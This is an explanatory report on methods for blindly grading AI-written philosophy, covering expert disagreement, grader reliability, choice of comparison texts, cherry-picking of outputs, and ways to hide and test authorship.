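# Blind expert grading of AI-written philosophy and the limits set by expert disagreement

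## What blind expert grading of AI-written philosophy is

Blind expert grading of AI-written philosophy is a method for measuring how well an AI system does philosophy. Philosophers read texts, some by an AI system and some by human authors, and score each one without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote it. Researchers then compare the scores. The method adapts the anonymous marking and refereeing that universities and journals have long used for human work.

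In many other fields, researchers have simpler tests. They can run a program that an AI system wrote, or compare its answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one. Such tests need an answer key or an equivalent procedure, and philosophy mostly has neither.

### The missing answer key

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey gives the clearest picture of how far professional philosophers agree. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023).

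One question concerned Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and a second box, which you can see holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Among the philosophers who answered, 39.0% accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, 31.2% favored taking one, and 30.2% gave some other response, so an examiner who counted only the most popular answer as correct would fail 61% of them.

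The survey shows similar splits on older questions. On abstract objects such as numbers, 41.9% of respondents favored nominalism, which denies that they exist, and 38.4% favored Platonism, which affirms it. In ethics, where respondents could choose more than one view, 37.0% favored virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32.1% deontology (which starts from duties) and 30.6% consequentialism (which starts from outcomes).

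Philosophers agree more on some questions. Almost 80% accepted that an external world exists and that we can know about it. But the majority view is a poor standard for grading answers. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat their results as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth. A system trained on enough philosophical writing could also repeat the majority view without being able to defend it. The low response rate leaves some doubt about the exact percentages, but non-respondents would have to favor one answer very heavily to turn the Newcomb result into a consensus.

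### Why arguments may be easier to grade than conclusions

A philosopher who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can still judge an essay that argues for taking one. They can check whether its premises support its conclusion, whether it states the rival view fairly, and whether it answers the obvious reply. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) relies on this to test AI systems on questions that experiment and proof cannot settle. It collects ratings of arguments because nobody can verify the final answers.

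Another reason is that people can often recognize work better than their own. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog observes that it is easier to recognize that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, did very good philosophy than to match him. If so, human graders could assess an AI system somewhat more skilled than themselves, and the essay proposes that they grade competence rather than agreement. This observation about experts is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure it, and Bentham's Bulldog concedes that it may stop holding at some level of skill.

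Graders also can't cleanly separate the quality of an argument from its conclusion. Most philosophical arguments rest on at least one premise that somebody rejects, and a grader who finds that premise obvious will think the argument is strong, while a colleague may think it is unsupported. Likewise, a consequentialist may think an objection that appeals to individual rights begs the question, while a deontologist thinks it settles the matter. Some disagreement about answers therefore affects scores for reasoning. A grader may also reward an argument because they like its conclusion, a fault known as conclusion bias. Even perfectly fair scores would measure skill rather than truth, since (as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges) an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might argue equally well for incompatible views.

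### Essays, objections and referee reports

Graders can score several kinds of philosophical text. An essay, which defends a thesis over several pages, comes closest to what philosophers publish, but it takes a long time to read, and its score has to sum up many virtues and faults.

An objection, or critique, is an argument against a stated position. It can be as short as a paragraph, so a panel can score many of them, and graders only have to decide whether the critique damages the position and how badly. Grading critiques does not test whether the AI system can build and sustain a view of its own.

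A referee report is the assessment a journal commissions before deciding whether to publish a manuscript. Anyone grading the report has to know the manuscript too, because a confident, well-phrased report may describe a mistake that is not in the manuscript.

### Writing philosophy and judging it

How well an AI system writes philosophy is a separate question from how well it judges philosophy. Researchers measure its writing by having philosophers score its texts. They measure its judging by having the system and philosophers score the same texts, then checking how closely the system's scores match the philosophers' scores. This report calls a system that scores texts an "AI judge" and uses "grader" only for humans.

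Published results often cover only one of the two abilities, writing objections or judging them. Cooper and colleagues can test either with LMCA, their set of expert-rated critiques, but only the judging result currently counts toward their overall index. A higher index score is therefore not direct evidence that a system writes better objections.

Two studies from outside philosophy, one of AI as a writer and one of AI as a judge, had different findings. The University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) summarizes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors blindly rated short answers to questions from contracts courses. They rated the AI-written answers above those of their colleagues. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test in which three leading AI systems marked more than 750 student essays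 and matched the human degree class only about half the time. Neither study could replace the other, but their subjects and tasks differ too much to conclude that AI systems write better than they judge.

The distinction matters most when an AI judge scores AI-written work. In *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher"), Takeshita and Matsuda (2026) built a system that reads a philosophy paper and writes a commentary on it. They ran it five times with each of three OpenAI models on one of their own papers, about Daniel Dennett's philosophical method. GPT-5.2 then scored the commentaries out of 100 and gave its own the highest average, 85 or more. Takeshita and Matsuda suspected that the model might favor its own work, so they repeated the scoring with GPT-5, which also ranked GPT-5.2's commentaries first. When they read the commentaries themselves, they found the summaries excellent and the criticism well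 organized but sometimes shallow. The second judge's agreement makes self-preference a less likely explanation for the ranking, but the meaning of a score of 85 remains unclear without evidence that either model can tell good philosophy from competent prose.

### The basic terms in a small example

Suppose three philosophers each score the same four essays from 1 to 10. An AI system wrote essays A and C, and human philosophers wrote B and D, the comparison texts. The grading is blind because none of the graders knows who wrote which essay. They use a rubric, a set of written instructions for what to score and what each score means. For example, a 9 for argument might require an essay to answer the strongest objection to its thesis. The table shows two possible sets of scores.

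| Essay | Author | Scores, near agreement | Average | Scores, disagreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | 7, 7, 8 | 7.3 | 10, 7, 5 | 7.3 |
| B | Human | 6, 6, 5 | 5.7 | 4, 9, 4 | 5.7 |
| C | AI | 5, 4, 5 | 4.7 | 3, 2, 9 | 4.7 |
| D | Human | 3, 3, 4 | 3.3 | 6, 3, 1 | 3.3 |

The averages are the same in both cases, with the AI-written essays ahead by 1.5 points. When the philosophers nearly agree, each rates the AI-written pair higher, and dropping any one philosopher leaves the order of the essays unchanged. When they disagree, each has a different favorite essay. The second philosopher prefers the human-written pair by 1.5 points, while the third prefers the AI-written pair by 4.5. Without the first philosopher, essay B would come first, and without the third philosopher, essay C would fall to last.

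Reliability is the name for what separates the two cases. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the texts, as opposed to differences between graders or chance. It is high in the first case and low in the second, and a reader who saw only the averages could not tell which case had occurred. (Four essays would be too few to support a general claim about AI systems in either case, however well the graders agreed.)

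Low reliability also lowers the ceiling, the best result that a flawless performer could expect. Suppose the averages in the table are the true values and an AI judge scores every essay correctly. In the first case, its scores fall within one point of every philosopher's. In the second, its score for essay C differs from the third philosopher's 9 by more than four points, so it looks wrong even though it is right. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement among their own experts that a judge giving the best possible ratings on LMCA would score roughly 85 out of 100. An AI system that scored 80 would therefore be about 5 points below the ceiling, rather than 20.

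The third philosopher may have scored essay C differently from the other two because of a careless reading, in which case adding a few graders would reduce the effect of that mistake. Or the third philosopher may value a bold thesis while the other two value caution. Adding graders would then show how common each preference is among philosophers, but not which one the score should reflect.

Blinding also withholds information that may bear on quality. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that authorship is evidence of quality, because a reader who knows that a respected colleague chose the words has better reason to take them seriously than one who knows that a language model produced them. Losing that evidence may be a real loss for someone deciding what to read. A study that aims to measure the text excludes it on purpose, because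 graders who counted the author's reputation would be partly assuming the quality they were meant to assess.

### The evidence as of December 2026

No published study appears to have had a panel of philosophers blindly score full essays by current AI systems alongside essays by professional philosophers, although a recent preprint could easily have gone unnoticed.

The closest study to blind expert grading of AI-written philosophy used short answers to set questions. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, recruited 16 philosophy scholars and students as graders and followed them from 2023 to 2025. The graders proposed questions that they thought would best separate human answers from AI answers. Eleven professors then answered one question each, and a language model answered every question. The graders scored the anonymized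 answers from 1 to 5 on a rubric they designed, which covered accuracy, clarity, coherence, rigor, depth and originality.

| Year | AI system | AI average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI answers scored higher than the professors' on all six parts of the rubric. The gap was largest on coherence (4.7 against 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 against 3.6). If these scores are taken at face value, GPT-4.5 wrote better philosophy than the professors.

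Several features of the study give good reason to discount that reading. Only four or five of the graders in any year were professors, and several were undergraduates or master's students at the start. The professors who supplied the human answers drew their questions at random and received 40 yuan a year, about six dollars, so their answers hardly represent their best professional work. More seriously, Meng and colleagues don't report how far the graders agreed or any test of statistical significance, and they describe their data analysis as ongoing. A lead of 0.44 points could come from a panel like either one in the example above. GPT-4.5 also dates from early 2025, so the result does not describe the systems of late 2026.

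The study is more persuasive on the need for blinding. In interviews, the same participants grew firmer in denying that AI systems think philosophically, even as the blind scores rose. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) discusses a later workshop version of the paper, which concludes that the participants' beliefs failed to keep up with their own evaluations. Weinberg suggests that this may partly reflect a defensive moving of the goalposts. Meng and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the rubric may have missed things philosophers value, such as a willingness to question the premises of a problem. The scores don't show which explanation is right. Either way, asking philosophers what they think of AI-written philosophy gave a different result from having them score it blind.

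The remaining evidence is weaker. The philosophy section of *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, imitated Dennett. Experts identified the machine's texts more often than chance, but the experiment tested whether they could recognize an author, not how good they thought the philosophy was. Takeshita and Matsuda plan a blind test of their commentaries under conditions close to peer review but had not run it when they published. Bentham's Bulldog places current systems above most undergraduates and below doctoral students, but this is one reader's impression, and he knew where the texts came from.

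AI-assisted text already gets past journal referees. Max Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht, estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one tolerates. Human authors chose and edited that text, and the estimate does not measure how much of the reasoning came from AI. More direct evidence on whole essays may come from the *AI Philosophy Competition*, whose results are planned for the end of January 2027.

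## Choosing the texts and the human work to compare them with

A report that AI essays scored higher than human ones could mean that a chatbot outscored first-year students, or that a professor generated fifty drafts with AI and picked the best, which outscored an article in a leading journal. Which claim researchers can make depends on the texts they choose. They decide how long the texts will be, who writes the comparison texts, how closely the topics match, how much a person may help the AI system, and whether graders see all of its output or a selection.

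### Length and kind of text

At 200 words a minute, a grader needs forty minutes just to read an 8,000-word article, and could read about 26 objections of 300 words in the same time. Shorter texts therefore let the researchers include more of them, so they can cover more topics and one unusually good or bad text has less influence on the result.

A paragraph is too short to contain some of the faults that ruin long papers, such as a key term that changes its meaning halfway through, or a reply to an objection that abandons the thesis without saying so. A good result on short objections therefore supports a claim only about short objections. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested GPT-3's imitations of Daniel Dennett in answers of 37 to 146 words. They note that these answers lacked lengthy argument, and they leave it to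 later research whether longer ones would be as convincing.

A text of 700 to 900 words is a reasonable compromise. It has room for a thesis, an argument, an objection and a reply, and a grader can probably read and score it in about fifteen minutes.

### The level of the human authors

Undergraduate essays are easy to collect and come with an established marking scale. If an AI system's essays get similar grades, the system writes about as well as students on that course, which is little evidence of how it compares with professional philosophers.

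The best-documented example comes from literature. Revell, Yeadon and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT versus human essayists*, collected 28 commentaries by first-year English students at Oxford on seven passages of Old English poetry, taken from *Beowulf*, *The Dream of the Rood* and *The Wanderer*. They used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to write 40 more on the same passages. Experienced Oxford examiners marked the commentaries blind from 0 to 100, with one examiner for each. The AI commentaries averaged 60.46 and the student commentaries 63.57, both in the upper second class (60 to 69). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but this does not show that the two groups were equally good. The blinding was also imperfect, because the examiners correctly guessed the source of most commentaries.

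In their comments, the examiners described the AI essays as well organized and suitably academic in tone, but with little close analysis of the poems' sounds and words. Some AI essays named alliteration as a device and then quoted a line that had none. Revell and colleagues note that weaker students also describe a passage instead of analyzing it, so the student average included essays with the same fault. The highest-scoring student essays made original observations that the AI essays did not match. The same 40 AI essays might have scored well below essays by final-year or doctoral students.

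A study that makes claims about expert work should compare the AI system with published philosophers. But if they are the only human group and the system ties with them, a reader can't tell whether it writes as well as they do or whether the scores are too crude to separate anybody. Adding a less experienced group, such as doctoral students, helps because most people would expect published philosophers to outscore them on average. If the graders' scores show that gap, a tie between the AI system and the philosophers is much stronger evidence that the system writes as well as they do. If not, the researchers should distrust the tie or consider whether experience makes little difference in texts this short.

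Using two human groups also makes the result easier to interpret, because the study can report that the AI system scored halfway between doctoral students and published philosophers, rather than only that it scored 0.4 points lower.

### Fresh or published work

Using published articles avoids the cost of commissioning new work. They usually show their authors' best work, after months of revision. Journals have also selected them, and Daily Nous describes publication in *Noûs* or *Ethics* as evidence that several experts judged an article worthy after rigorous review. This makes published work a demanding comparison, since an AI system's first draft could fall well short of a published article and still match its author's first draft.

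The article may be in an AI system's training data, however, and a grader may recognize it. A recent article may also be partly AI-written. Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, links to an essay by Amos Wollen, who argues that some authors in philosophy journals are using AI to write their articles without disclosing it. If the comparison texts include AI-assisted articles, the study will partly compare AI with AI, and any difference between AI and human work will probably look smaller than it is. Revell and colleagues avoided this by using only student essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Philosophers could set the same cutoff for articles, but older articles are more likely to be in the training data and familiar to the graders.

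Commissioning fresh texts avoids most of these problems and lets researchers give the human authors and the AI system the same prompt. The main worry then is that a philosopher writing on an assigned topic for a small fee won't work as hard as they would for a journal.

Even a famous and willing author can write an unrepresentative text. When Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked Dennett whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, he replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs because they aren't autonomous agents, and joked that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. He later told them he wished he had added a sentence, because he regards chess-playing computers as agents of a very limited sort. A grader might have marked the answer down for leaving out a qualification that Dennett wanted to include.

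A study can therefore use published human work to test whether AI-written philosophy meets a journal's standard, and newly written human work to test whether an AI system does as well as philosophers under the same conditions.

### Matching by topic and length

If the human essays are about ethics and the AI essays are about logic, a difference in scores may come from the topics. The usual remedy is to give every source the same prompts and compare the texts prompt by prompt. Revell and colleagues used the same passages for students and GPT-4, but not the same number of essays from each. One passage had nine essays from each source, while another had one student essay and three from GPT-4. The overall averages therefore weight the passages differently for students and for GPT-4. Comparing the essays passage by passage would fix the weighting, but the result for a passage with only one student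 essay would depend mostly on chance.

Whoever chooses the prompts can also bias the result. Meng and colleagues' graders proposed questions that they expected to separate human answers from AI answers, which probably favored the professors. A study that lets the AI system's users pick any topic favors the AI. Both are legitimate tests, but neither measures performance on an ordinary range of philosophical questions.

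The texts should be similar in length because graders may mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one. Schwitzgebel and colleagues threw out GPT-3's answer if it was more than five words shorter than Dennett's answer to the same question. They cut each remaining answer at the first full stop after it reached that length. This keeps the lengths close, but it can damage an argument. One of GPT-3's answers on free will mentions different types of freedom but ends after describing only one. The cut may explain the abrupt ending, but someone grading the answer's quality couldn't know that. Stating a word limit in the prompt is safer because the author can then plan for it.

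### Why telling texts apart is not the same as grading them

Schwitzgebel and colleagues were otherwise careful about the texts in the Dennett experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (gave it extra training) on most of a corpus of 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett. Dennett wrote answers to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. The researchers then asked the model the same questions and collected four answers to each. They also checked for copying and found only 21 strings of six or more words that the model's answers shared with the training texts, most of them generic phrases.

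For each of ten questions, participants saw Dennett's answer mixed in with the four by GPT-3 and tried to pick his, so guessing at random would have been right 20% of the time. They then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how closely it resembled what Dennett might say. A group of online participants, few of whom had heard of Dennett, were given only five questions. They tried to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and rated how closely each answer resembled what a real human philosopher might say.

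| Group | Participants | Correct picks | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of GPT-3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants | 98 | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The researchers had predicted that the experts would be right at least 80% of the time. The experts did not do detectably better than the blog readers, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy. The online participants were right 24% of the time, which was not significantly different from guessing.

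Schwitzgebel and colleagues treat these results as an indirect measure of quality. They reason that if experts struggle to tell a machine's answers from a leading philosopher's, the machine's answers must be good, and they conclude that the quality was often very high. This reasoning has some force, because if no expert could beat chance even after careful study, the two sets of answers could hardly differ in any quality that experts can see. But the experts beat chance by a wide margin, and we can't tell from their success rate whether they noticed better philosophy or something else.

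The experts sometimes identified Dennett's answer by cues unrelated to the quality of its argument. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry," while nearly all of GPT-3's answers that named them used surnames.

Experts can also mistake a weak answer for Dennett's. On free will, 11 of the 25 experts chose a GPT-3 answer that describes only one type of freedom and contains almost no argument, while 8 chose Dennett's. The GPT-3 answer sounds like Dennett because he is a compatibilist, meaning he holds that free will can exist even if physical forces determine everything we do, and compatibilists often start by distinguishing kinds of freedom.

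The ratings have the same problem, because they measure resemblance. The experts gave one GPT-3 answer about consciousness an average of 1.20, one of the two lowest ratings in the study. The online participants gave the same answer 3.59, above their average for Dennett's own answers. The experts were judging whether Dennett would say it, and the online participants whether any philosopher would. An AI system that produced a brilliant argument against Dennett's views would have failed the experts' test. The researchers would have had to ask for quality scores to find out how good the answers were.

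### How much help the AI system may have

Texts described as "AI-written" can involve very different amounts of human work. At one extreme, a person gives a system a topic and accepts the output. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an essay of about 2,300 words by Clips, an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to the accompanying note, Clips wrote it in a single session and no human supplied any premises. Weinberg was not sure whether it was a prank, which illustrates how hard it is for an outsider to check such a claim.

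A developer can also build the guidance into software. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) presents Pensatura, a prototype that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing. It coordinates separate AI tasks that investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and assemble an answer. It also checks formalized arguments with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Graders of a Pensatura essay would be scoring this whole system, and their results might not hold for the same underlying model given a single prompt.

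At the other extreme, a philosopher directs the writing. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein explains how he used Anthropic's model Claude to produce an article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published. Claude wrote most of the text. Goldstein supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the prose. He compares his role to that of a heavy-handed doctoral supervisor. The article is good evidence of what a professional philosopher and Claude can do together, but nobody can tell from the finished text how much of its merit is due to Claude.

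Counting who wrote the words doesn't solve this. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) treats prompting, reading and revising as part of how a scholar develops an argument, not only how they express it. On this view, a person who rejects three drafts and asks for a stronger objection has done some of the philosophy without writing any of the essay. That seems right, at least when the person can say what was wrong with the drafts.

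A study of what an AI system can do alone should therefore fix its prompts before anyone sees an output, and allow no feedback afterwards. A study of guided work can allow any amount of feedback, but it should record every instruction and the hours spent. It also needs a different comparison, most naturally work that the same philosophers, or similar ones, produce in the same number of hours without AI. The difference in scores then estimates what the AI system added.

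### All outputs or only the best

Researchers cherry-pick when they generate several texts and show graders only the best. Suppose an AI system's essays would average 60 marks with a standard deviation (a measure of how far marks typically fall from the average) of 7.5, roughly the spread that the Oxford results imply. If the marks follow a bell curve, the best of *n* essays will on average score

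60 + *r* × *d* × 7.5

where *d* depends on the number of essays (1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty) and *r* is the correlation between the chooser's impression of an essay and its mark. A perfect chooser has an *r* of 1 and would get about 71.5 marks from ten essays, which turns an upper second into a first. A chooser with an *r* of 0.5 would get about 66. The real gain in quality would be smaller, because some of the spread in marks comes from the examiners and not from the essays.

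The formula shows that the result depends on the chooser's skill as well as the system's. Someone who can't tell a good essay from a bad one gains nothing from having fifty to choose from. If the chooser is a philosopher, a high score for the chosen essay partly measures that philosopher's judgment.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues never used quality to choose among GPT-3's answers, but their length rule still affected which answers participants saw. For most questions they discarded at most two outputs. For two of Dennett's longer answers, they needed 16 and 22 attempts to get four usable outputs, so participants saw only the minority that were long enough. They also discarded one answer for describing Dennett in the third person and another as potentially offensive.

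Revell and colleagues generated 48 essays and dropped eight as clearly unsuitable because they were bulleted lists, did not address the set passage, or closely resembled other AI essays. These exclusions may matter a good deal, since a student who ignored the set passage would still get a mark, and a bad one. If the eight essays had each received 40, the lowest passing mark, the AI average would have dropped to about 57, and the students' lead would have grown from 3 points to 6.5. The AI average may also understate how well the essays generally did, because one examiner gave two of them 25 and 30. Without those two, the average would have been about 62.

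The fairest way to choose texts depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about typical output, graders should see the first text the system produces for each prompt, including the failures. If it is about the best a user can get, researchers can select from the system's output, but they should report how many texts they generated and who chose among them, and they should allow similar selection of the human work. Published articles roughly meet this last condition, because their authors and journals have already discarded weaker work.

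### A contest for the best guided work

The *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley organized, combines most of these choices. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by October 31, 2026. AI had to generate most of each essay, but the rules allowed some human guidance. Every entrant also had to submit a methodology report explaining how they had produced the essay. The organizers named twelve philosophers to the judging committee, including David Chalmers, John Hawthorne, Hilary Greaves and Cian Dorr, and said others would join. The top three essays win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and the committee can award another $5,000 for creative methods.

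The competition is a good way to find out how good AI-written philosophy can be when people try hard to get the best from it. Entrants could discard as many drafts as they liked and choose topics that suited their systems, and the committee will choose among the entries. If its members agree that the winner deserves a place in a good journal, that will be strong evidence that guided AI can produce such an essay at least once, but not of how often it does, because nobody will have graded the discarded drafts. A disappointing winner would be harder to interpret, since the people with the best methods may not have entered.

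The methodology reports should show what the successful entrants did, but they can't establish why it worked. Someone who builds an elaborate series of prompts may also be a better philosopher or have spent more hours on the essay. Weinberg also quotes a rule that lets autonomous AI agents enter through a human custodian, who supplies a name and email address but doesn't count as the author, so an agent's unaided essay could compete with one that a professor had steered for weeks.

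The choice of judges may matter too. A post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, also titled *AI Philosophy Competition*, praises the judges but says they lean toward fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. Entrants knew most of the judges' names in advance, so they had a reason to write for them. A strong winner in formal epistemology, which applies logic and probability to questions about belief, would be weak evidence of how well language models do the history of philosophy.

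The competition cannot show whether AI systems write better philosophy than humans, because it has no human entries. Committee members can compare the winner with human papers they remember, but they will know that AI wrote it, which could make them harsher or more generous.

The organizers could add a human comparison later by commissioning essays on the winning topics and having new graders score both sets blind. But this would compare the best of many contest entries with a handful of commissioned essays. To compare the best of both fairly, they would need to hold a human contest with similar prizes and a similar number of entries.

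### A sample design: 40 prompts and three sources

Suppose researchers want to know how well a current AI system, working alone, writes short philosophical essays compared with doctoral students and published philosophers. Two philosophers who will neither write nor grade any essays prepare 40 prompts, five in each of eight areas of philosophy. Each prompt states a claim and tells the author whether to defend it or argue against it in 700 to 900 words. The three essays on each prompt therefore argue for the same conclusion, so a grader who dislikes that conclusion has the same reason to mark down all three.

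| Source | Authors | Conditions | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | One named version of one model | The prompt and a search tool, with no human feedback | 40 |
| Doctoral students | 20 students, two prompts each in their own area | One week, any literature, no AI | 40 |
| Published philosophers | 20 philosophers, two prompts each in their own area | One week, any literature, no AI | 40 |

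The researchers assign the prompts within each area so that human authors can't pick the easy ones. They pay enough to get serious work. At $300 an essay, the 80 human essays would cost $24,000, more than twice the competition's prize fund. They ask the human authors to sign a statement that they did not use AI, and they accept that some may sign it falsely.

The researchers also write down the exclusion rules before generating any essays. Any author, human or AI, whose essay misses the word limit gets one request to fix it. The researchers replace an AI essay only if the system returns nothing or refuses the task, and they report every replacement. If an author misreads the prompt, they keep the essay and count its low score.

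For each prompt, the researchers subtract the philosopher's score from the AI system's score, then average the 40 differences. They do the same for the AI system and the students, and for the students and the philosophers. Suppose the philosophers average 7.0 out of 10, the students 5.5 and the AI system 6.5. The AI system's average would then be two-thirds of the way from the students' average to the philosophers'. If the students also averaged 7.0, the researchers would need to find out why the expected gap between students and philosophers was missing before drawing many conclusions about the AI system. Whether 40 prompts are enough to estimate these differences precisely depends on how closely the graders agree.

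For a small extra cost, the researchers can have the AI system write five essays on each prompt. The graders still score only the first, and the researchers publish the other four. Later, a philosopher who knows none of the scores could pick the best of the five essays on each prompt for a new round of blind grading. The difference between the two rounds would estimate how much cherry-picking raises the scores.

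## Hiding which texts AI wrote

Researchers can withhold who wrote each text, but the grading is blind only if graders can't work it out for themselves. The Oxford examiners usually could, and Cooper and colleagues concede that AI authorship was often obvious in LMCA. Graders who recognize AI-written texts may let their opinion of AI affect their scores.

### Removing clues that have nothing to do with philosophy

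Researchers can begin by copying every text into one plain template, which removes file names, author details, dates, tracked changes, and differences in font and spacing. Appearance can affect marks even when every author is human. In a comment on Daily Nous, Matthew Braham says that while marking 49 handwritten answers to an ethics exam question, he noticed he was lenient with elegant handwriting and harsh with the rest.

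Punctuation can also reveal a text's author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked AI systems to identify which company's model had written a text and to explain their answers. According to the explanations, OpenAI's models use curly quotation marks and omit the comma before "and" in a list, Google's Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and Anthropic's Claude puts spaces around its dashes. A copy editor can standardize all of these without changing the arguments.

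References need more care, because a false one can suggest that AI wrote the essay but is also a real fault in it. The Prindle Institute (2026) discusses a medical ethics commentary in which a critic found invented citations and others that didn't support the claims they were cited for. He took these as signs of AI use and complained that no reviewer or editor seemed to have noticed. Researchers should put all references in the same citation style but leave the false ones in, since removing them would improve the essay. They can have an assistant check every reference in both the human and AI essays and give the graders the results.

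Each grader should receive AI and human texts in random order. Graders should know that AI may have written some of the texts, but not how many. A grader who knows that AI wrote six of twelve essays will assume, after picking out six, that humans wrote the rest. Varying the number between graders also limits what they can learn by comparing notes.

Once a grader has scored every text and can no longer change the scores, the researchers ask them to guess who wrote each one, how confident they are, and why. If the researchers asked after each text, the grader would look for signs of AI from the second text onward. They should also ask whether the grader recognized the text or its author, because a philosopher may recognize a colleague's favorite example without suspecting AI.

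### How well readers recognize AI prose

Some readers are very good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested this with journalism rather than philosophy in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They collected 150 articles of under 1,000 words from American newspapers, magazines and a news agency, and had language models write 150 more with the same titles and subtitles.

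In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who didn't use language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles, but also labeled about half of the human ones as AI. They did little better than chance, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often used language models for writing, but had received no training, caught 93% of the AI articles in the same batch and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

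The frequent users looked for words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament," and for formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The other readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone. Accuracy varied even among the frequent users. One of them caught only 17% of the articles by o1-Pro, an OpenAI model from late 2024, and none when the researchers had prompted it to sound more human.

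Readers did much worse in other studies. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, summarizes earlier experiments in which people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50% to 52% of the time and training raised accuracy to only about 55%. These results are compatible with Russell and colleagues' if most participants had little experience of AI writing. Braham reports that his colleagues scored between 53% and 66% on a test made from hotel reviews, though the reviews were short and formulaic.

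Nobody appears to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with philosophical essays, so it is unclear how well philosophers would recognize the AI-written ones. Philosophers who use chatbots to draft or edit will probably recognize AI prose more often than those who don't. Excluding them would make the panel less representative of the profession, so researchers should instead ask all graders how they use AI and compare the scores frequent users give with those the other graders give.

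AI systems are now excellent detectors. Desai and colleagues tested them on more than 36,000 documents, including student essays, peer reviews and academic writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about as well. (One of the study's authors works for the company that makes Pangram.)

AI models can often identify human authors too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Success depended on how familiar the author was to the model. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it did not know at all. A grader who asked a chatbot about an essay might therefore learn the name of a published philosopher, but would be less likely to learn the name of a doctoral student.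 Researchers should forbid graders to paste the texts into a chatbot, and they shouldn't call an AI judge blind just because they removed the authors' names.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

Medical researchers have the same problem when patients guess whether they received a drug or a placebo. A common test is Bang's blinding index, which the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues proposed in 2004:

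index = (correct guesses − incorrect guesses) / all guesses

If graders are right 70% of the time and wrong 30% of the time, the index is 0.4. It is 1 if they are always right, −1 if they are always wrong, and 0 if they do only as well as tossing a coin. "Don't know" answers count only in the total, so 50 correct guesses, 20 incorrect ones and 30 "don't knows" give an index of 0.3.

*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) applies the index to a trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) had made the initial interpretation. For the AI interpretations, the cardiologists gave 557 correct guesses, 427 incorrect ones and 756 "don't knows," an index of 0.07. For the sonographers' interpretations, the index was 0.09. The blinding worked well, but this is weak evidence that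 it would work for philosophy, since an essay leaves much more room for a recognizable style than a scan reading does.

Researchers should calculate the index for AI and human texts separately. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* describes an acupuncture trial in which most patients believed that they had received real acupuncture, whichever treatment they got. Among patients who had real acupuncture, 33 guessed that it was real and 11 that it was a sham, an index of 0.5. Taken alone, that index would suggest that the blinding failed. Among patients who had the sham treatment, 36 guessed that it was real and 9 that it was a sham, an index of −0.6. A suspicious grader who attributes most essays to AI would produce the same pattern.

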